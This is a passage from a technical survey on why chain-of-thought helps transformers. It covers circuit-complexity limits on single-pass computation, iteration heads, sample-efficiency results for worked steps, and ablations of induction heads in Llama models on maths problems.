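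Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model needs at least $k$ written tokens unless its size grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input divided by $k^6$. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) show in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that a single attention-only layer with $k$ heads can't make $k+1$ hops without written tokens, whatever its width or precision.

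### What a single pass can compute

The general limits come from comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that compute on bits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. NOT takes one input, and the others take any number. These circuits can count using majority gates, so TC⁰ includes adding a long list of numbers and multiplying two large ones.

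A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its number of layers is fixed and its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof. A small constant-depth circuit can imitate each part of a layer, using majority gates to compute attention's averages. Connecting these circuits for a fixed number of layers keeps the total depth constant.

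Keeping track of five cups while someone shuffles them $n$ times is probably outside TC⁰. Repeatedly combining the shuffles in pairs gives the final order in about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so a model whose depth grew with the logarithm of $n$ could do it. No one knows a method with constant depth. Any problem in NC¹, which allows logarithmic depth but only two inputs per gate, can be converted into a shuffling problem of this kind. If a fixed number of layers could solve the shuffling problem in one pass, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

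### How much written steps add

The effect of written steps depends on how their number grows with the input length $n$:

| Written steps | Problems the model can solve | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Logarithmic |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ | Logarithmic |
| Proportional to $n$ | All regular languages, but nothing that takes much more than quadratic time | Logarithmic |
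| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Logarithmic |
| $T$, if polynomial in $n$ | Everything that circuits with $T$ gates can compute | Constant |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because there are few possible chains. With two possible tokens per step, ten steps allow only 1,024 chains. A circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) placed such models in a possibly larger class, problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Li and colleagues later tightened the bound to TC⁰ for numbers with a fixed decimal point. The result concerns problem classes as inputs grow, so a few written steps may still help a particular model.

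If the number of written steps can grow linearly with the input length, a model can write the order of the cups after each shuffle. More generally, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The problems these machines can solve are called the regular languages.

For polynomial time, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape, by writing one token per machine step. Each token records what the machine wrote and how the head moved, so the transformer can reconstruct the tape from its own text. It adds up the moves to find the head's current cell, attends to the token from the head's last visit there, and reads what the machine wrote.

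Attention makes the addition awkward because it produces averages. If the head is at cell 3 after 10 steps, the model gets $3/10$. After 40 steps, it gets $3/40$ for the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a normalised vector:

$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\; y,\; -x,\; -y)}{\sqrt{2(x^2 + y^2)}}$$

Both $\phi(3/10, 1/10)$ and $\phi(3/40, 1/40)$ equal $\phi(3, 1)$, because normalising removes the common factor. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if they stand for the same cell. For cells 3 and 4 it is about 0.997, and for cells 100 and 101 it differs from 1 by about 5 parts in a billion.

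Ordinary softmax attention would barely distinguish such scores. The construction therefore assumes saturated attention, which puts all its weight on the best match or divides it equally among tied matches. It also assumes that a position can't attend to itself and that a layer can normalise a chosen part of the residual stream instead of all of it. The upper limits in the table's linear and polynomial rows don't need these assumptions.

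In Li and colleagues' construction, the transformer writes the value of one circuit gate at each step. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, gate 3 is NOT of the first input, and gate 4 is AND of the second input and gate 3. The model writes 1 for gate 3, then uses that value and the second input to write 1 for gate 4. Each position's encoding contains the type of the next gate and the location of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and a feedforward layer computes the result. The circuit's wiring is built into the model, so the theorem allows a different transformer for every input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one model for all lengths.

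### Conclusions that depend on conjectures

The results in the table are theorems, but whether written steps add power depends on whether the classes differ. A model can't follow the cups in a single pass if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. At logarithmic precision, a polynomial number of steps adds power if TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. If it did, constant-depth transformers whose width grew with input length could solve all of these problems without writing anything.

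Sanford and colleagues also show that, if the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true, the number of layers needed for the $k$-hop task must grow with $\log k$. This lower bound applies for certain ranges of $k$ and when the model's width times its number of heads grows more slowly than $k$. The conjecture is about many machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds. It states that the number of rounds they need to distinguish one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$ nodes grows with $\log N$.

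Li and colleagues proved that if precision stays constant as inputs grow, a model that writes no steps, or only logarithmically many, can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. Constant precision is realistic in that real models often use 16-bit numbers regardless of input length. AC⁰ circuits can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, but a model that writes a linear number of steps can do so by recording the running result after each bit. This separation between models with few and many written steps doesn't rely on a conjecture.

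Whether TC⁰ equals polynomial time was still an open question in August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) likewise calls it a central open problem to find a function that needs more than polynomially many gates in TC⁰-style circuits. AI systems have since settled several famous questions in complexity theory, but apparently not this one. Judging by their titles, the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), released in October, include no separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ and no proof of the cycle conjecture.

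In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP that concerns circuits that add and multiply instead of using logic gates. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because both lie inside P.

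Most researchers expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but such expectations can be wrong. AI systems recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP then raised it to 96%.

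### From the theorems to better answers

The theorems suggest an explanation of why chain of thought improves answers, but it requires four premises:

1. The problem needs more serial depth than the model's layers provide.
2. This shortage of depth is why the model fails when it answers directly.
3. Training has produced weights that write correct intermediate steps.
4. The final answer depends on those steps.

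It is hard to show that a particular model lacks the depth to solve a particular problem. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and a model with dozens of layers may have enough depth for every input it receives. Wei and colleagues' cafeteria problem needs only 23 − 20 + 6, and even adding up a long list of numbers is in TC⁰, so no theorem explains why a large model would need to write those two operations down. Limited depth is a more plausible explanation for why written steps help on long problems in which each step changes what the next one has to do.

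A model can also fail at a direct answer because training did not find a one-pass solution that exists. Written steps make training easier by supplying a correct result at every stage, which would help even if depth were no obstacle. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained small transformers in three ways:

- **Base:** the model learned only from final answers.
- **Hint:** the model also learned to output the intermediate results while reading the input, but never read them back.
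- **Chain of thought:** the model wrote the intermediate results and could read them.

One task was composing permutations of five objects, as in the cup problem. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing, even with hints. With a chain of thought, even shallow models learned the task. The researchers counted a chain as correct only if the model predicted every token in it. Chain of thought also greatly improved accuracy, especially in shallow models, on repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, two other tasks that probably need many serial steps. This is good evidence that reading the steps back helps beyond the additional supervision they provide.

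But chain of thought also helped with adding numbers modulo 7, which is in TC⁰. Shallow models with hints did well on sequences of moderate length, but models that wrote their steps did much better on long ones. A gain from written steps is therefore not evidence that a problem is impossible in one pass. Training did find the parallel solution in the $k$-hop models, but they were trained directly on that one task, with every number of hops from 0 to 16. Ordinary text does not provide this kind of training.

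A limit such as TC⁰ holds for any weights that training could produce, whereas a construction, like those for gradient descent, shows only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also requires attention to distinguish scores that differ by a few billionths. Researchers have used small models trained on worked steps to study whether training produces a circuit that can take one step at a time. Even when a model writes correct steps, its answer may come from latent reasoning, so testing whether the answer depends on the steps requires changing them and seeing whether the answer changes.

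## Iteration heads and learning to reason from worked steps

Written steps give a transformer the depth for long computations, but training still has to find weights that carry out each step correctly. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained small transformers on worked steps and found a two-layer attention circuit that carries out the steps, which they named an iteration head. Other studies explain why worked steps make a task easier to learn, even for a model that has enough layers to answer directly.

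### The circuit on a parity problem

In an iterative task, a model can go through the input one item at a time and update a state. If $x_t$ is the $t$-th input item and $s_t$ is the state after it, then

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The starting state and the update rule $F$ define the task. In the parity task, for example, the model must determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The state starts at 0, and $F$ adds each new bit modulo 2. For the input 1 0 1 1, the states are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last state is the answer. In copying, a simpler task, $F$ ignores the old state and returns the new item.

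The model reads the input, then a token that marks its end, and then writes the states. This is what an iteration head has to fetch at each step:

| Current position | Current token | Position of end mark | Position to fetch | Item there | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | End mark (state 0) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

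At position 7, the model has written two states and needs the third:

1. The head in the first layer attends to the end mark and copies its position code, 5.
2. The first feedforward layer combines this with the code of the current position and computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The head in the second layer uses the result as its query, attends to position 3 and copies the item there, which is 1.
4. The second feedforward layer adds this item to the last state, 1, and outputs 0.

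The last state is the current token, so it is already in the residual stream and no head has to fetch it. The circuit uses two layers because the position of the end mark depends on the length of the input, and the model has to find the mark before it can compute where to attend. Only the last of the four stages depends on the task, so the other three would be the same for copying.

An induction circuit also has one head in each of two layers, but it matches content, whereas an iteration head matches position. At position 7, the current token is 1, so an induction head would attend to the tokens at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, each of which follows a 1. It would skip position 3, which the model needs, because the token before it is 0.

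### Iteration heads in trained models

Cabannes and colleagues trained models with two layers and one head per layer on sequences of up to 32 items. They plotted the attention of a parity model as it processed 29 bits. From every position after the input, the first layer's head attended to the end mark, and the second layer's head shifted its attention one position along the input for each state the model wrote. For inputs of a given length, these patterns hardly changed with the bits, whereas an induction head's pattern would.

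Forcing both heads to attend only to their ideal targets left accuracy perfect. Blocking either head from attending to its target reduced accuracy to nearly chance. These interventions on attention are good causal evidence that the models use the circuit.

The comparison of models with and without written steps used a task in which each update multiplies the state by the new item and adds 1, modulo 11. The order of the items matters. Starting from 0, the input 2 then 3 gives a final state of 4, but 3 then 2 gives 3. Over a range of lengths and embedding sizes, two-layer models that wrote their steps did clearly better than both two-layer models that answered directly and one-layer models that wrote steps.

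The results on parity were less favourable to written steps. A model can solve parity without iterating by counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd. With 32-dimensional embeddings and inputs of up to 32 bits, models that answered directly did better than those that wrote steps. Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of subtracting positions in so few dimensions. A one-layer model also learned to write correct parity steps, so it must have used a different circuit. Some two-layer models with small embeddings learned a compromise: the first layer copied each item to the next position, and the second layer attended only to every other position.

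If only the last stage depends on the task, a model that has learned to copy should need little further training to learn parity. Cabannes and colleagues tested this by training a model on copying and then retraining only its second feedforward layer on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes over the data. The attention weights had not changed, so the same circuit could fetch the items for both tasks. In other models, the second head's OV circuit and the output layer also helped compute the update.

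Training on a different task first can reduce the total amount of training needed. With inputs of up to 16 bits, a model trained only on parity needed about 1,000 passes to learn it. A model that first spent 200 passes on the multiplication task needed fewer than 30 more to learn parity. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that parity is slow to learn because many circuits can solve it and their training signals compete, whereas a task that depends on order allows fewer solutions.

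In these tasks, every state is a single token, and each step uses one new input item, in a fixed order. In a school maths problem, the next number the model needs could be anywhere in the text, and the model also has to decide what to do with it. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that earlier layers of a large model could compress a whole sentence into something like $x_t$, but they did not test this. Showing that pretrained models use such a circuit would require studying those models directly.

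### Fewer training examples with sparse steps

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied a harder parity problem, in which only $k$ of the $n$ input bits count and the model has to find out which ones. If bits 1, 2 and 4 of a five-bit input count, the running results for 0 1 0 1 0 are 0, 1 and 0.

Without the steps, the model trains only on inputs and answers. No single bit or pair of bits correlates with the answer, so a guess with two of the three bits right predicts the answer no better than a guess with none right. With 30 input bits, there are 4,060 possible sets of three and 27,405 possible sets of four.

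The steps break this search into small ones. The first result always equals bit 1, and the second differs from the first exactly when bit 2 is 1. At each step, the model only has to find which of the $n$ bits explains the change. Wen and colleagues call this sparse dependence, because each step depends on only a few earlier tokens.

They proved two results for simplified transformers that can represent the answer with or without steps:

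- With steps, a one-layer model can learn the task from a number of examples roughly proportional to $n$. Its attention at each step ends up almost entirely on the one input bit it needs.
- Without steps, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with $k$, provided that training passes over the data only a fixed number of times and the model is not too large.

The proof of the first result also describes how the circuit forms. The feedforward layer first learns the correlation between each step and its input bit, which gives attention a signal to focus on that bit. The feedforward layer then learns to combine the bit with the previous result.

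Experiments with standard transformers matched the theory. On 100-bit inputs, a one-layer model with worked steps learned the task even when all the bits mattered, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to $k$. Without steps, the model failed to learn the task within the allowed number of examples once four bits mattered.

Models can also learn to answer directly, without worked steps, if training repeats the same examples. On 20-bit inputs with six relevant bits, most models learned to do this from 10,000 examples, each repeated up to 1,000 times. With steps, five passes through the data were enough. A larger dataset did not always help: a four-layer model learned to answer directly from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. The exponential advantage of steps therefore applies when each example is used only once or a few times, although steps also saved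 a lot of computation when examples were repeated.

Wen and colleagues looked for the same sparsity in a pretrained model, Qwen2-7B, on school maths problems. They measured how widely each head spreads its attention, from 0 for a single token to 1 for an even spread, and took the lowest value over all positions in a text. The values were lower for solutions with steps than for bare answers, but a text with steps has more positions, so its minimum would tend to be lower anyway. Comparing models on the same texts avoids this problem, and a version of Qwen2-7B trained further on mathematics had sparser attention than the original. That version differs in more than its exposure to worked steps, so the result only suggests that the steps caused the change.

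The parity data also used the same order of steps throughout, although the relevant bits can be added in any order, and real collections of worked solutions mix many styles. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that mixing sources can make learning hard again. They studied a class of simple step-by-step generators that is easy to learn from one source of steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn the class in general from two sources that always reach the same correct answers by different steps, even if every training solution is labeled with its source.

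The difficulty is knowing which source's method to use on a new question. A learner can train a separate predictor on each source, but each predictor is reliable only on the kinds of question its source covered. If a rule that is hard to learn determines which source answers which question, the learner can't tell which predictor to trust. The learner could still give one answer per source, and one of them would probably be right. Joshi and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for a learner that can choose which questions to ask each source. Their hardness result shows that correct steps are not always enough, but it concerns the worst case and does not imply that ordinary mixed datasets are this difficult.

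*The Kinetics of Reasoning*, a 2025 study of transformers trained on symbolic tasks, found that worked steps sped up generalisation in most cases but did not overcome the difficulty of more complex tasks, such as finding the items that two lists share. It also reports an early phase in which models often gave correct answers while skipping or contradicting their steps.

### Filtering the examples in a prompt

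Worked steps can also reduce the number of examples a model needs in its prompt. Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought*, trained transformers on prompts whose examples all came from the same small neural network, with a new network for each prompt. The network turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ intermediate numbers $s$, and then into one output $y$:

$$s = \max(0,\, Wx), \qquad y = v^\top s$$

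If the examples include only $x$ and $y$, the model has to infer $W$ and $v$ together, which takes at least on the order of $kd$ examples. If they also include $s$, the model can learn the two steps separately. It can learn $W$ from $x$ and $s$ with about $d$ examples, because each example gives information about every row of $W$. It can learn $v$ from $s$ and $y$ with about $k$. The same examples serve both steps, so the total is on the order of the larger of $k$ and $d$.

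The researchers call the selection of the relevant part of each example filtering. They constructed a transformer in which attention does the filtering and later layers fit the selected data by gradient descent, much as in the constructions for in-context regression. Trained models gave these results for $d = 10$ and $k = 8$, with up to 100 examples:

| Examples show steps | Model writes steps | Result |
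|---|---|---|
| No | No | Even a 12-layer model failed |
| Yes | No | A 12-layer model succeeded, but a 6-layer one did not |
| Yes | Yes | A 6-layer model succeeded with about 60 examples |

The first two rows differ only in what the examples show, so steps help partly by providing more information. In the last two rows the examples are the same, but a model that writes its steps needs fewer layers. Sixty examples is far above $d$, so the theory should be read as describing how the number of examples grows. In the experiments, that number doubled when $d$ doubled and stayed the same as $k$ went from 4 to 16, consistent with the theory.

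To test for filtering more directly, the researchers used a chain of six steps, each applying one of four fixed matrices. They replaced everything in the examples except the input and output of one step with random numbers. The model's error on that step did not change, so its prediction must have relied only on the relevant parts of the examples. This is clear evidence that the model filters the examples, but the researchers did not identify the heads responsible.

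The same experiment shows how writing out steps can make memorisation easier. There are 4,096 ways to combine four matrices over six steps. A model that wrote all six steps needed to remember only the four matrices, and it could identify the whole chain from one example. A model that wrote no steps did no better than ordinary linear regression.

The tasks are artificial in that every example has the same steps in the same places, and each step is a simple function the model can fit from a few data points. Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues leave open whether filtering works this way in mathematical reasoning or code, where the relevant part of an example has no fixed position.

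### Joining facts that seldom appear together

A language model can benefit from intermediate steps even if its training data contains no worked solutions. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France to its capital's climate. If the model first writes "Paris", it can use two associations it has seen often.

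For three variables, where $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, the reasoning amounts to

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose $A$ makes $B$ true with probability 0.9, and $C$ is true with probability 0.8 if $B$ is true and 0.1 if $B$ is false. Then, given $A$, $C$ has probability $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. A model that has never seen $A$ and $C$ together can calculate this from the two links. Prystawski and colleagues found that without the intermediate step, models tended to rely on how often $C$ is true in general.

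Researchers trained transformers on samples from networks of 100 yes-or-no variables with random links between them. Each sample showed only a small neighbourhood of linked variables, and some pairs never appeared together. The researchers then tested the models on those pairs. The models estimated the probabilities much better when they first wrote out values for other variables, whether the researchers or the models chose those variables. Writing out values for irrelevant variables did not help.

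Two control conditions support the explanation. When samples showed nearly all the variables at once, writing intermediate variables did not help substantially. When samples showed groups of largely unrelated variables, the models did not learn reliable links to join. The models also did not need steps for variables that had often appeared together in local samples, because they could already predict these almost perfectly.

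Learning from local samples was also efficient. After training on about 120 million tokens of local samples, a model that wrote out its steps estimated the unseen pairs accurately. A model that didn't write out steps needed more than three times as much training to do as well, even though its samples were nearly complete and included those pairs.

Prystawski and colleagues averaged each estimate over ten sampled chains. With only a few chains, the error was high, because each chain includes only one value of $B$ and the estimate should account for both. An ordinary chain of thought is a single sample, so it may help less when the links are uncertain. The researchers also selected networks with strong links between distant variables, where reasoning could help more. Real text has no such clean set of variables. The explanation also applies best to models that reason without worked examples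 in the prompt.

### Chains longer than those in training

With worked examples in the prompt, a model can also learn which facts to join. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, tested this with chains of letters and numbers. For example, B might equal A plus 1, and C might equal B plus 2. Training texts contained only short pieces of the chain, mixed with unrelated letters that had random values, as in A = 100, Z = 3, B = 101, H = 1. In the test, the model had to write the full chain, such as A = 100, B = 101, C = 103.

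Without examples in the prompt, models nearly always failed. They could calculate the right value for any letter once it was written, but they couldn't predict which letter to write next. When the prompt contained an example of the full chain with different numbers, they copied the order of the letters and filled in the right values, even though the full order never appeared in the training data. Further examples did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

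The gains depended on the length of the pieces in training. Accuracy was low when the pieces were less than about 0.3 times as long as the full chain, and rose sharply from that point. Three letters in training could therefore be enough for a chain of ten. The following results are for test chains of five letters and training pieces of up to three:

| Layers | Heads per layer | Complete chain correct |
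|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 76.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 77.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2% |

All five models calculated the values perfectly, so they differed only in how well they reproduced the order of the letters. The smallest design that worked reliably had two layers with two heads each. The one-layer model with two heads seems to come fairly close, but it reproduced the order in only 14% of cases on sequences like those in training, where unrelated letters made copying harder.

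Yin and Wang explain this with an induction circuit that operates at the commas between items. In the first layer, attention at each comma gathers information about the two letters before it. In the second, attention at the comma after "A = 105" locates the place in the earlier example where B followed A, and the model writes B next. To calculate B's value, the model has to retrieve the value of A and ignore the rest. A probe could recover the value of the relevant letter from the model's activations with about 80% accuracy, compared with around 10% or less for other letters.

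The evidence from attention patterns and probes is correlational, and Yin and Wang did not ablate the heads. They did prove that a two-layer transformer can implement the whole procedure. The main limitation is that the prompt shows the model which pieces to join and in what order, so the experiment shows that models can apply separately learned rules along a given path but does not show that they can find the path themselves. Yin and Wang also caution that their conclusions may not hold for models trained on natural text.

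### Splitting one large choice into small ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer an explanation that does not depend on the architecture. They treat a direct answer as one choice among $N$ possible answers, and a chain of thought as a series of choices among fewer options. Their starting point is an estimate of how often a trained classifier makes mistakes:

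$$E \propto m^{2/d}\, D^{-1/d}$$

Here $m$ is the number of options, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. More options increase the error in two ways, each contributing a factor of $m^{1/d}$. Each option has fewer training examples, so a new input is further from the nearest relevant example. The options also lie closer together, so the classifier's output has to change more quickly between them.

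If every step has to be right, the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step. Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers and $d = 4$, so that the error for each choice is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. Different ways of splitting the choice then compare as follows:

| Steps | Relative error |
|---|---|
| One choice among 10,000 | 100 |
| One among 10, then one among 1,000 | 34.8 |
| Two choices among 100 | 20 |
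| Four choices among 10 | 12.6 |
| About 13 choices between 2 | 18.8 |

The error is lowest when every step has the same number of options, ideally $e^{d/2}$, or about 7.4 in this case. With fewer options per step, the extra steps add more error than the easier choices remove. When there are few possible answers, splitting the choice into steps can increase the error. With four answers, the relative error is 2 for a direct choice and 2.8 for two successive choices between two options.

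In small transformers trained on tree-shaped tasks, error was lowest when every level had the same number of branches. The evidence from larger models is weaker. Nadgir and colleagues used different instructions to vary how much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 wrote on maths problems, and error was often lowest at an intermediate length. But longer instructions also asked for more explanation and checking, so the content of the solutions changed as well as their length. Even when the researchers grouped competition problems in the way that gave the clearest signal for DeepSeek-V3, the hardest group had no clear best length. They acknowledge that these results do not prove a best length exists.

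The theory also compares upper limits on the error rather than the errors themselves. It requires each option to correspond to a connected region of inputs, and the estimate failed when the researchers grouped image classes at random. Most importantly for reasoning, the theory assumes the model already has a set of plausible next steps and only has to choose among them, so it does not cover problems where the difficulty is coming up with a step at all.

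### Continuing past the training length

A model can also go wrong by repeating a slightly inaccurate step too many times. Researchers have studied this with gradient descent, an iterative task whose state is the current estimate of the weights. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) reports that training on worked steps can teach a transformer this procedure, but it is not yet known whether the same approach works when the steps differ from one another.

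*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses what happens when such a model takes more steps than it saw in training, and distinguishes two kinds of failure. In error accumulation, each step adds an error that later steps don't correct. In error amplification, each step also magnifies the errors already there. If every step adds an error of 0.01, the total after 100 steps is 1, whereas an initial error of 0.01 that grows by 10% per step reaches about 138.

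The outcome depends on the amount of training data and the length of the prompt. If each prompt has more examples than the problem has dimensions, the model learns the exact procedure once

$$M(K-1) > D$$

where $M$ is now the number of training problems, $K$ the number of steps shown for each and $D$ the number of dimensions. (The first step does not count because it starts from zero, where the part of the model that training adjusts has no effect.) In 96 dimensions, this takes more than 96 problems with two steps each, or more than 24 with five. The model can then continue correctly for any number of steps, however few it saw in training. With less data, its errors accumulate.

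With shorter prompts, the model needs more data, and adding worked steps can at first make long runs worse. A model that has partly learned the procedure may amplify its errors, and only further training makes it stable. Takanami and Pehlevan derived these results for very large problems and a model with a single trainable matrix, but experiments with ordinary softmax attention showed the same behaviour. All of these models read their current state back exactly, as a vector, and have no access to earlier states. A language model, however, can reread everything it has written, which could help it detect a mistake or lead it to repeat one.

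## Attention heads during chain-of-thought reasoning in pretrained models

Cabannes and colleagues found iteration heads in small transformers trained on one artificial task at a time. A pretrained language model that solves a maths problem in words has far more heads and a less regular task. It has to find numbers anywhere in the question, follow the form of any worked examples and keep track of its own results. These steps all involve copying from earlier text, and induction heads are the best-understood mechanism for copying in transformers. An obvious test is to remove the induction heads and see whether the model can still reason in steps.

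### Removing induction heads from maths solutions

Song and colleagues ran this test on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Each prompt contained ten problems with worked solutions, followed by a new problem. The researchers also made a symbol version from 12 of the benchmark's problems by replacing names and objects with strings such as "@%" and drawing new numbers. As in their other ablations, they removed the heads with the highest induction scores and compared this with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

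| Model | Heads removed | GSM8K, induction heads | GSM8K, random heads | Symbol version, induction heads | Symbol version, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 11% | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 1% | 7% | 8% | 16% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 59% | 59% | 87% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 21% | 52% | 53% | 80% |
| Llama 2 70B | 250 | 1% | 50% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 89% | 89% | 96% | 96% |
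| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 92% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | 150 | 86% | 89% | 61% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 250 | 51% | 87% | 51% | 94% |

In the 70-billion-parameter models, 250 heads are about 5% of the total. Removing them left Llama 2 almost unable to solve the ordinary problems, while removing random heads lowered its accuracy by only 9 percentage points. Llama 3 barely changed on the ordinary problems until more than 150 heads were gone, but its accuracy on the symbol version had already dropped to 61% by then. Llama 3 may have more heads that can copy, so others take over at first, but the experiment doesn't test this.

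On the name and category tasks described earlier, removing induction heads hardly affected performance on prompts with ordinary words. It does affect performance on maths problems with ordinary wording, probably because the numbers are arbitrary, so the model can't fill them in from memorised facts.

Ablation may reduce final accuracy much more than it reduces accuracy at each step. If a solution requires 12 correct copies and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 12 right in 89% of solutions. If ablation lowers the rate for each copy to 80%, the model gets all 12 right in only 7% of solutions. A drop in final accuracy from 59% to 1% could therefore come from a moderate loss of reliability at each step.

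*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists conditions for such claims. The intervention must isolate the head, the starting score must leave room for a measurable change, and the effect must exceed that of matched controls on data not used to select the heads. Song and colleagues' experiment isolates heads well because it intervenes on each one before the layer mixes their outputs. They also selected the heads using random tokens, so the selection was independent of the maths test. But Llama 2 7B scored only 11% before the intervention, so its score could not fall far. The random control heads also came from anywhere in the model, so some of the difference in effect may be due to which layers the induction heads are in.

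### Three sources for copying

Song and colleagues suggest that one possible reason a chain of thought depends on copying is that the model reuses its intermediate results. One of their GSM8K examples shows that numbers from the question can be copied too. Jerry gets 80 logs from each pine tree, 60 from each maple and 100 from each walnut, and cuts up 8 pines, 3 maples and 4 walnuts. The solution multiplies the number of trees of each kind by the logs per tree, then adds the products to get 640 + 180 + 400 = 1220.

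| Part of the solution | Where the model can copy it from |
|---|---|
| 80 and 8 in the first multiplication | The question |
| The layout, and the symbols that mark the final answer | The worked examples |
| 640, 180 and 400 in the addition | The model's own steps |

Removing an induction head disrupts all three kinds of copying. The benchmark's solutions also repeat each calculation in a bracketed annotation, so a model that follows this format has to write 80, 8 and 640 twice in a single step.

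Models' output confirms that they draw on several sources. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the words in models' solutions with those in their prompts. On arithmetic problems, the numbers came mostly from the question, while words for actions and order, such as "add" and "before", came more often from the worked examples. Models that followed the usual structure of a solution more closely also scored higher on GSM8K, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.92 across prompts. The study did not examine attention heads, but its results make it plausible that losing the format alone would lower accuracy.

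The ablation also does not show which function of the removed heads matters. Song and colleagues did not exclude FV heads from the ablation, and Yin and Steinhardt found that excluding them removed most of the effect of ablating induction heads on few-shot accuracy. The prompt contained ten worked examples, so some of the removed heads may have encoded the task instead of copying numbers.

An experiment could separate these possibilities as follows:

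1. Choose problems whose intermediate results appear in neither the question nor the worked examples.
2. Select induction heads and skip any with high FV scores.
3. Give the model a correct solution up to the number being tested, so that earlier mistakes can't accumulate.
4. Block the heads' attention to one source at a time: the question, the worked examples or the model's own steps.
5. Measure how far the correct number's logit falls, and compare this with blocking other tokens in the same source and with blocking other heads in the same layers.

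If the model reuses its results through these heads, blocking their attention to the model's own steps should make 640 less likely in the final addition but not change the probability of 80 in the first multiplication. If 640 remains likely, other heads may have copied it, or the model may have multiplied 80 by 8 again. Changing the written 640 to 650 would help tell these apart, because the model would use 650 if it copied the number and 640 if it recalculated it.

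*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) studied how Qwen3-14B chooses between similar codes for written notes. Blocking one head's attention to earlier mentions of a competing code typically eliminated the head's entire effect on the choice, while blocking its attention to matched mentions of other codes had no effect. This establishes that the head works by reading the competing code's mentions, but not that it uses the code's identity.

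### Several pathways to each step

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, traced where Llama 2 7B gets the words of its reasoning. They used puzzles about invented categories. In one, the prompt states that all tumpuses are bright, that every lempus is a tumpus and that Max is a lempus, and the model has to decide whether Max is bright. It can't have memorised facts about tumpuses, so it has to reason from the prompt. This also reduces the role of feedforward layers, which store many of a model's facts. After six worked examples, the model wrote solutions like this one:

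| Sentence | What it requires | Main sources of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a lempus. | Choosing where to start and copying | Question |
| Lempuses are tumpuses. | Finding the next statement and copying | Question |
| Max is a tumpus. | Combining two statements | Question and the model's own steps |
| Tumpuses are bright. | Finding the next statement and copying | Question |
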